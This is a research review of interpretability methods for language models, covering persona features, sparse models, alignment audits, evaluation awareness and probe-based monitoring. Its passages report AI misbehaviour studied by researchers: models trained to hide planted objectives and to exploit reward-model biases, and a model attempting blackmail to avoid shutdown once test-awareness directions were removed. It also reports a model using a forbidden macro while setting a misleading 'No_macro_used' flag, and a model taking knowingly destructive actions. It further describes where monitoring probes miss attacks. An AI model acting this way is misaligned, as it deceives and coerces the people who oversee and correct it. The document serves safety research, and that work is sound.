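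Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many personas from its pretraining text, including bad ones. A persona that gives bad advice makes the fine-tuning answers more likely, so training strengthens it, and the model also picks up the persona's other behaviour. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning to give bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning, which supports this account.

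The steering results partly reflect how the latents were selected, since the researchers chose the ten for their effect on misalignment. The same latents worked in models fine-tuned on different subjects, which is more informative. The toxic persona latent also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. But no single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of bad behaviour. The toxic persona latent, for example, led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors.

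The latent could also serve as an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while scores on the misalignment tests were still zero. Those tests detected a problem only when the share of bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Training on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model previously trained on insecure code to 0.1%. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5% in the same number of training steps, but the resulting model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training on another subject may therefore suppress the spread of bad behaviour without fully removing the habit of writing insecure code. In a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours also remained above their original levels.

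Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case, because they already knew what behaviour to look for and could compare the model before and after brief fine-tuning. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, so someone who did not know about the misalignment might also have found them.

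In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open models. Steering with a single latent produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Fine-tuning also weakened latents for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. They searched a million web documents for text associated with the harmful latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that the personas come from pretraining.

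The J-lens gives related evidence from a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. Anthropic's researchers read the model's J-space on ordinary coding requests at three stages of training. After the model trained on documents describing ways to cheat, but before any reinforcement learning, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space at the start of its replies. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks made these words more common, and later safety training only partly reduced their frequency.

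### Forcing most weights to zero

All of these methods try to understand a model after ordinary training, but researchers can also change the training to make the model easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could have only a few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

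The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss below a fixed limit. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. Removing just these circuits from the full model severely harmed its performance.

One circuit, which closes a string with the matching quotation mark, has only nine connections. One early neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second neuron's output to copy its type.

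Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Knowing this, the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a nested list has two opening brackets. After 10 tokens, the average is 0.2 and the model correctly closes both. After 40 tokens, the average is 0.05 and the model closes only one. The model did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

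Gao and colleagues chose three simple-looking tasks to study in detail, and each took a researcher about a day. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret, but training them takes a lot of compute. At the highest sparsity, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total, and training computes gradients for all of them. Gao and colleagues could not yet scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

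They therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with learned maps that translate activations between the two at each layer. A researcher could then study the sparse model to understand the ordinary one, but these results are preliminary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

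### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, has tried a less restrictive approach at a larger scale. Its model Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, and training requires it to express much of its output in terms of named concepts. The results below all come from the company's own paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

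The company first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents, then trained a model to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. Steerling-8B learns from both the text and the labels. It is a diffusion language model, so it learns to fill in masked tokens instead of only predicting the next one. Masking a word to see how much it matters is a fairer test in Steerling-8B than in most models, because it processed masked text throughout its training.

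A concept module sits between the transformer's last layer and the unembedding. It splits the final vector into contributions from concepts and a remainder, so the logit of each token y is an exact sum:

logit(y) = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ is the contribution of one concept, and ρ is the part not attributed to any concept. If "tourism" contributes 2 to the logit of "beach", removing it lowers that logit by exactly 2. A researcher can also strengthen or weaken a concept this way without retraining the model.

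The equation guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but the concept labels can still be wrong. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The module also does not show how earlier layers determine which concepts activate. Madsen and colleagues say their claim does not cover every neuron or attention head.

The module contains 4% of the model's parameters. To measure its effect on capability, the company trained models with and without it over a thousandfold range of compute, using both diffusion and ordinary next-token prediction. It reports that the module shifted the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount, and concludes that the loss of capability from interpretability does not grow with scale. But the effect of a fixed change in an exponent can still grow with compute, and a change of 0.01 alters the predicted quantity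 by about 7% over a thousandfold increase.

The company's measures of interpretability also improved with scale. One of them is how accurately the model predicts concepts, but larger models would probably do better on this anyway because they train on the concept labels. The evidence would be stronger if people outside the company could use the concepts of larger models to predict their behaviour more accurately.

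Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The models also differ in data and architecture, so this gap does not measure how much interpretability reduces performance. Equal-compute comparisons with and without the module are more informative, but they do not show how large the reduction would be in a model much larger than 8 billion parameters.

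## Transparency through audits of a model's internals

Unlike Steerling-8B, most models don't have named concepts built in, so people who want to know why a model misbehaves have to investigate it after training. Researchers call a search for hidden or unintended behaviour an *alignment audit*. A model's activations can suggest explanations that its text does not, but every method of reading them makes mistakes, so auditors also need evidence from other sources.

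### From Russian answers to faulty training data

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, a distressed user wrote in English late at night and mentioned drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" is an obvious possible cause of the switch.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA, which describes activations in sentences, over the transcript. Its descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, as if the model had already inferred that the user's first language was Russian. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They also counted the languages named in the NLA's descriptions of five transcripts, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The descriptions named the model's eventual language well before the switch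 and hardly ever named other foreign languages, so the NLA was not just mentioning foreign languages at random.

These readings suggested that someone had translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. Training on such pairs would have taught the model to guess a user's native language from slight cues. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

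The faulty examples are the strongest evidence, because they exist whether or not the NLA is reliable. The champagne test is causal, but it covers only the word "vodka". A more direct test would suppress the model's representation of Russian, or retrain the model without the faulty examples.

The audit might also have succeeded without the NLA. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined four of the published NLA case studies, including this one, and reported that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone, though an investigator might still have had to choose among several plausible guesses. Part of the NLA's account also conflicts with results from the J-lens, a tool that lists single words. When an auditing agent used it to read the same transcript, it found nothing specific to Russian before "vodka". Either the NLA's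 early reading was false or the J-lens missed it, and the faulty training data does not settle which.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this: a latent for "ends in 91" was already active on the question. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

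### A game with a planted objective

Because nobody knows the right answer in advance in a real audit, researchers test auditing methods on models in which they have planted a hidden objective. Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025 with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5.

They first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The study supposedly listed 52 biases that all reward models share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. Human teams had to discover the objective behind this behavior. Three of the four succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*, but success depended heavily on access to the training data.

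Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a version of this task to agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. Every agent could talk to the model, and some could also use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To win, an agent had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases in reward models, rather than just notice the chocolate.

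Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and found NLA descriptions that connected the chocolate to known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had latents for individual habits but not for the idea that connected them.

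A win rate of 12% is low, but an auditor can repeat the investigation. If the runs were independent, 20 of them would include at least one win with probability

1 − 0.88²⁰ ≈ 92%

compared with at most 46% at a win rate of 3%. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

The researchers' choice of layer helped the NLA. They trained it on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The NLA also benefited from starting as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned from the invented documents, although the NLA's own training text contained none of them. This second advantage is fair because a developer could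 start an NLA this way in a real audit.

NLAs also didn't help when agents could search only the pretraining data. The agents searched for something like "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. When they could search all the data, they mostly looked in the later stages of training, and NLAs raised their win rate.

The J-lens also detects the same objective. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, "reward" and "bias" often appear among the J-lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's reply, even when the question is "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appears for a comparison model without the objective. The researchers knew which two words to count, but an auditor would have had to pick them out from ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

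### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Results from a single planted objective may not generalise. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted the behaviour in each model through either example conversations or documents about it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if one of the agent's ten guesses was right.

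| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied prompts for raw text completion | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer has to continue | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools use a second language model to write varied inputs, which often lead the audited model to reproduce traces of its training. None of these tools examines the audited model's internals.

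Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. Agents with these tools had an average success rate of 46.9% on those models, compared with 40.2% for agents using chat alone. The tools made little difference for models trained on conversations. After the stronger training against confession, agents with the tools did 3.5–3.8 percentage points worse than agents without them.

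Part of the problem was how the agents used the tools. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, so agents followed false leads. But an SAE helped agents detect opposition to AI regulation in one of the easier models, raising their success from 1 run in 16 to 8. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the prompting tools raised it to 15. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so a stronger agent might learn more from the same readings. The benchmark did not include NLAs or the J-lens.

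### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find with internal tools. Brief training on a narrow subject tends to leave concepts active that are unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can find the behaviour by looking for words that do not belong. For example, "reward" would stand out in a reading taken while the model multiplies 17 by 23. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often something in the prompt, so a reading that includes it does not stand out.

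Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of natural behaviours and investigated them by editing prompts. For example, when Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script in which `randomNum(max, min)` produces a random number, it wrongly gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the model made this error in only 1 of 30 answers. It had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

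The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. It always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also consult an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle. None of the three tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' readings usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, NLA descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

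The test did not allow steering or patching, because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment that Opus was supposed to predict. It also covered only behaviours with a clear cause in the prompt, which an auditor can investigate without internal tools for about $1–2 each. Internal readings are most valuable for questions that editing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model internally represents a situation as a test without revealing this in its output. But researchers have less reason to trust a tool on such questions if it fails on ones they can check.

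### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

A model that detects a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Sometimes the model writes that it may be in a test. Researchers use the term *unverbalised evaluation awareness* for cases where the model represents this possibility internally but doesn't write it down.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured it in Opus 4.6 on seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. For each transcript, they ran an NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's responses, and a grader judged whether each description referred to a test. They flagged the transcript if at least one description did. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

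The NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic reports that the NLA flagged 16% of transcripts on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. It also flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

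These percentages do not measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test on one token in 1,000, independently each time, the 50-token rule would flag about 5% of transcripts. A rate of 26% requires such mentions on only about 0.6% of tokens. The rule can also miss awareness. On a blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than those in which the model openly wrote about being tested, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near those passages. The grader also counted descriptions in which the model merely recognised the format of SWE-bench, which is different from suspecting that someone is testing its honesty.

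Comparisons between conditions are more informative. For eleven of the tests, Claude rewrote the prompts to look more like real use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness also moved the rate in the expected direction. The steering result is weaker evidence, because adding a vector related to tests might make the NLA mention tests even if the model's belief did not change.

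The J-lens gives similar results. Its awareness score compares the words "fictional" and "simulation" with 100 unrelated words. The realistic prompts lowered this score on all eleven tests, and the drop was clear on eight. In a separate comparison, the score was higher at a position the NLA had flagged than at an unflagged one about 85% of the time. Since both methods read the model's activations, their agreement makes it less likely that one of them is wrong, but it does not prove what the model believes.

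### Removing "fake" and "fictional"

To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to remove that suspicion. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail test. The model, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day. While the model read the emails, the J-lens showed words such as "leverage" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

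The researchers removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and word fragments related to artificial situations, at every token and throughout the middle layers. They sampled 30 responses to each of six versions of the test, with and without this ablation:

| | Normal model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes that the situation is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

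The increase in blackmail is too large to plausibly be chance, so the normal model's perfect record on this test overstated how safe it would be if it believed the situation was real. But the model still did not attempt blackmail in the other 93% of responses, and mostly gave ethical reasons, so recognising the test was only part of why it behaved well.

Most of the normal model's responses openly mentioned the test, so this experiment shows that evaluation awareness affects behavior but doesn't show whether *unspoken* awareness does. The ablation might also have harmed the model's judgment in other ways. Removing an equal number of unrelated directions would help rule this out.

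### How system cards use internal evidence

When developers release a model, they publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE latents as practical tools in its alignment assessment.

*An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's activations and suppressed it to see whether the model behaved differently. In an example of apparent cheating from the same system card, the model was told not to use macros but used one anyway and set a variable named `No_macro_used` to `True`. Its text did not explain why. NLA descriptions called the variable a trick to mislead whoever was checking the code.

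The variable's name already suggests that explanation, and NLA claims are often wrong. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* puts their accuracy at about 64% for general themes and 24% for specific details such as quotations and numbers. Both figures are for claims about the input text, not about a model's motives.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. This affects how to fix the behaviour, since a model that does not recognise a boundary needs different training from one that knowingly crosses it. But Anthropic based its overall comparison of Mythos 5 with earlier models on tests of behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues note that in the cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic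 applies internal tools to questions with no known answer and hedges most of the examples. Internal evidence in these cards mainly helps to interpret what the model did, and is less important in judging how safe it is.

### When an audit finds nothing

A clean audit is only as reassuring as the audit's ability to find a problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and that an audit finds such a motive 12% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one clean audit, the chance of a hidden motive is

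(0.1 × 0.88) / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9) ≈ 8.9%

so the audit has barely changed anything. Twenty independent clean audits would lower it to about 0.9%. But repeated audits with the same tool are not independent if the tool reads the wrong layer, or if the motive takes a form that the tool cannot express. An NLA at the wrong layer could miss the motive every time. Likewise, a model with a backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, and automatic habits may bypass the J-space.

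The 12% also comes from a planted objective, and the figure for one that arose naturally could be much lower. Measuring that figure directly would require a collection of models whose natural objectives are already known.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic or its fellowship programme. Some of it is unfavourable to internal tools, including results from *AuditBench* and the study by Karvonen and colleagues. Outside researchers can test the methods on open models, but they cannot repeat the audits of Claude.

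## Robustness to unfamiliar inputs

Auditors can test a model only on the inputs they have, but people later use it on others. Researchers call inputs *out-of-distribution* when they differ systematically from those used to build or test a system, and models are usually less accurate on them. Knowledge of a model's internals might help someone predict these failures, remove the cue that causes them, or detect them while the model is running. There are also simpler methods for each of these tasks, such as checking the model's confidence, collecting better training data, or asking another model to read the text.

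### Predicting wrong answers from a known mechanism

People usually use the probability a model gave its answer to guess whether the answer is right. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They reasoned that when the model solves familiar problems with a particular mechanism, its answer to an unfamiliar problem is more likely to be right if that mechanism is still working.

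Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks this by patching. In the IOI prompt about Mary and John, the right answer, "Mary", is the first of the two names. The researchers have already found the part of the model's activations that records whether to output the first or second name. They copy this part into a run on another prompt, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", which the model normally completes with "Anna". If the copied part means "first", the model should now answer "Tom". They repeat this with several prompts, and if the expected name appears in nine out of ten, the score is 0.9.

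The test covered five tasks, each with two changes that made the model less accurate without changing what the task required. For example, rephrasing the sentences about names lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 71%. The probe predicts whether the model's answer is correct from the activation at the last prompt token. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the probe's AUC, where 0.5 is guessing, for four of the ten changes.

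| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Judging whether a price is within a range, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

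Counterfactual simulation was best on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84% over earlier methods. It had less of an advantage on familiar inputs, where confidence scored higher on the multiple-choice questions (0.810 versus 0.785) and the probe scored higher on the price task (0.955 versus at most 0.907).

The internal method therefore beat a simple behavioural one where it mattered most, but someone must first work out the mechanism. For the multiple-choice questions, which range from law to algebra, the researchers knew only how the model handles the format, and the gain was small. The method also needs an extra run for every prompt that receives the copied value. Finding a part of the model that affects the answer is not enough either, because some variables in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly.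 The model probably computes these variables easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

A model can also fail because it learned a rule that differs from the intended one but agrees with it on the training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted every training example. Under the first, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The second also requires proper nesting, so that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. The rules give different answers for strings such as `)(`, which never appeared in training.

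The researchers looked for attention heads that track nesting on familiar strings. In `()))`, the third and fourth symbols are violations, because by then more parentheses have closed than opened. At the end of the string, a head that tracks nesting gives all the violations more attention than all the other symbols, or the reverse. The researchers counted heads that did this on at least 80% of the strings with both kinds of symbol.

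Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings, and 68% of those that mostly followed the rule had such a head. To test prediction, Li and colleagues fitted predictors on some models and scored them on others. They compared the results with a baseline that used only each model's depth, width and weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small.

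| Predictor | AUC, random held-out models | AUC, unfamiliar combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Has a nesting head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the training settings were familiar, knowing them was more useful than looking inside the model. The internal evidence helped when they were not.

In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English sentences into questions. Of the 59 models with a head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary, 76% followed the grammatical rule on unfamiliar sentences. The models that did so made up 85% of all the models that followed the rule, which implies that about 53 of the 79 models (67%) followed it. A model with the head was therefore only modestly more likely to follow the rule than the average model.

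An attention head can predict that a model will follow a rule without helping the model follow it. When the researchers made attention uniform in the parentheses models, those with one kind of nesting head followed the nesting rule less, but those with another kind followed it more, so the second kind had been suppressing the rule it predicted. On familiar strings, the same ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points on average. A small effect on familiar inputs is therefore weak evidence that a mechanism doesn't matter on unfamiliar ones.

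This need not conflict with the finding that causal features predict best, because the two teams predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict individual answers from one model, where a broken mechanism is likely to produce an error. Li and colleagues compare many models, and an attention head that is a side effect of learning a rule can still show which models learned it. Li and colleagues' approach needs a large set of similar models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is already known, which nobody has for the largest language models.

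A much simpler way to find out which rule a model follows is to test it on `)(`. Internal evidence is more valuable when nobody knows which inputs to try. Eighteen of the one-layer models classified familiar strings almost perfectly but followed neither rule on the unfamiliar ones, judging each by its first symbol instead. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes using interpretations to design tests for failures that existing tests miss. A good example would be an interpretation that led researchers to test for a first-symbol rule before anyone had seen a model follow it.

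### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 competition that tests prediction on much harder problems. Participants must determine whether a model that solved an olympiad mathematics problem did so robustly. The models come from the top entries in the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a competition for AI systems.

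The organisers turn each problem into a template that generates variants. For example, one problem about a triangle becomes a program that takes the three side lengths as inputs and computes the correct answer. They run each model on the variants and label its original success as not robust if it fails on most of them. They leave out unclear cases. Participants receive the original problem, the model and the type of change, and predict the label. They may use weights, activations, word probabilities or any other information about the model's behaviour.

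The design has 150 problems for training and 30 private ones for testing. With at least eight models, this gives roughly 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. If the test cases were independent, a score near 70% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The true margin is probably larger, because each problem is used in several test cases.

Štefánik and colleagues tested two baselines on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the last input token reached 58.4% accuracy, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty while it wrote out its reasoning reached 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied by 7.5 and 10.1 points, so the order could change with more data, but these preliminary results provide no evidence that reading activations works better than measuring uncertainty. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

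Outside the competition, anyone who can generate variants can run the model on them, which is how the organisers get their labels. This behavioural test would be a strong alternative to even a winning internal method. An internal method would be useful if it took less compute, or if it worked for changes that nobody can easily generate.

### Removing a misleading cue

If a classifier relies on a cue that only happens to accompany the right answer, researchers can try to prevent failures on unfamiliar inputs by finding and removing the part of the model that represents the cue. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this with a method called SHIFT, using SAEs on Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters.

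Their classifier had to tell professors from nurses, but in its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. Nothing in these labels shows which of the two the classifier should learn. SHIFT handles this by having a person decide which latents are relevant:

1. Train the classifier on the language model's activations.
2. Estimate how much each SAE latent affects the classifier's output.
3. Have a person interpret the most influential latents and mark those that are irrelevant to the task.
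4. Set the marked latents to zero.

For the second step, the researchers use gradients to estimate the effect of setting a latent to zero. Suppose a latent for female pronouns has strength 1.5, and each unit raises the score for "nurse" by 2. Removing the latent should lower the score by about 3. If a latent for hospital wards has strength 1 and raises the score by 1 per unit, removing it should lower the score by about 1. A person would mark the pronoun latent for removal and keep the hospital-ward latent.

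The researchers then tested the classifier on balanced data, where gender does not predict profession. The table's second column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the classifier's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of gender and profession.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
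| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender, and retraining afterwards brought its performance close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing individual coordinates of the activations instead of latents raised accuracy to only 75.5%. These coordinates are not the MLP neurons that did well in Arora and colleagues' later comparison, so this result doesn't show that SAEs are necessary.

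Training on balanced data did about as well without any knowledge of the model's internals. Unlike that method, SHIFT works when balanced data is unavailable, and a person doesn't have to know the cue before reading the latents. Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on one task with two professions, a tiny model and a cue that was easy to recognise. SHIFT would not remove a cue that the SAE missed or that looked relevant to the task.

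Labels can also mislead researchers about how a model will handle unfamiliar inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* discusses a translation model whose internals could represent gender directly or use profession as a proxy for it. Both explanations can be reproducible, but they predict different behavior on unfamiliar inputs, so researchers need to test those predictions before deciding what to remove.

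*Concept ablation fine-tuning* removes a concept during training instead, so that the model doesn't learn to rely on it. If v is the concept's direction, with length one, each training step uses

h_new = h − (h·v)v

in place of the activation h. After training, the model runs without this change.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose a model predicts a score as w₁ × task + w₂ × cue, with both weights starting at zero, and the task feature and the cue are always equal in training. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each. Ablating the cue during training instead brings w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at zero. On an unfamiliar input where the task feature is 1 and the cue is −1, the first model predicts 0 and the second correctly predicts 1.

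The ablation can also affect the intended task. If the task feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with v, the ablation shortens the feature's vector to 0.8 of its normal length. The model then learns from activations that differ from those it will have after training. Researchers therefore have to check whether the unwanted behaviour has gone and how well the model performs on both the intended task and unrelated ones.

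The method could be used against emergent misalignment, but it would have to compete with brief retraining on good examples, which worked well in OpenAI's experiments.

### Probes as inexpensive monitors

Developers can't predict or remove every failure, so they also monitor models in use. They can have another language model read every request, but this can double the computation if the two models are similar in size. A probe needs little extra computation because it reads activations that the main model has already computed.

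In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe probes that read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Detecting these requests is harder than the task on which Smith and colleagues' linear probe was almost perfect, because many legitimate security questions resemble them.

Long prompts were a particular problem. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores:

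score = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and the 899,900 tokens of computer code around it score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code, so the probe misses the request.

Scoring a prompt by its highest token score would catch a short harmful passage but also cause more false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of triggering the monitor. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. A short harmful passage can still stand out, but a single odd token has less influence.

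The table compares this probe with two simpler ones and with two language models instructed to judge the requests. The long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and none of the three probes was trained on prompts of this length.

| Monitor | Short harmless coding prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
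| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% |

The new design largely solved the problem with long prompts, but helped less with conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns. The selected probe missed about a quarter of these attacks, three times its rate on short prompts and nearly twice Flash's rate. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but was 22 times as expensive to train.

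The researchers compared the monitors overall using a weighted error that counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This error was 2.64% for the selected probe, 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Pro. The paper's table lists a variant of the probe at 2.50%, which is worse than both Flash and Pro, although the paper says that this variant outperforms all the language models. The margins of error are wide, so the fairest conclusion is that the probes came close to the language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

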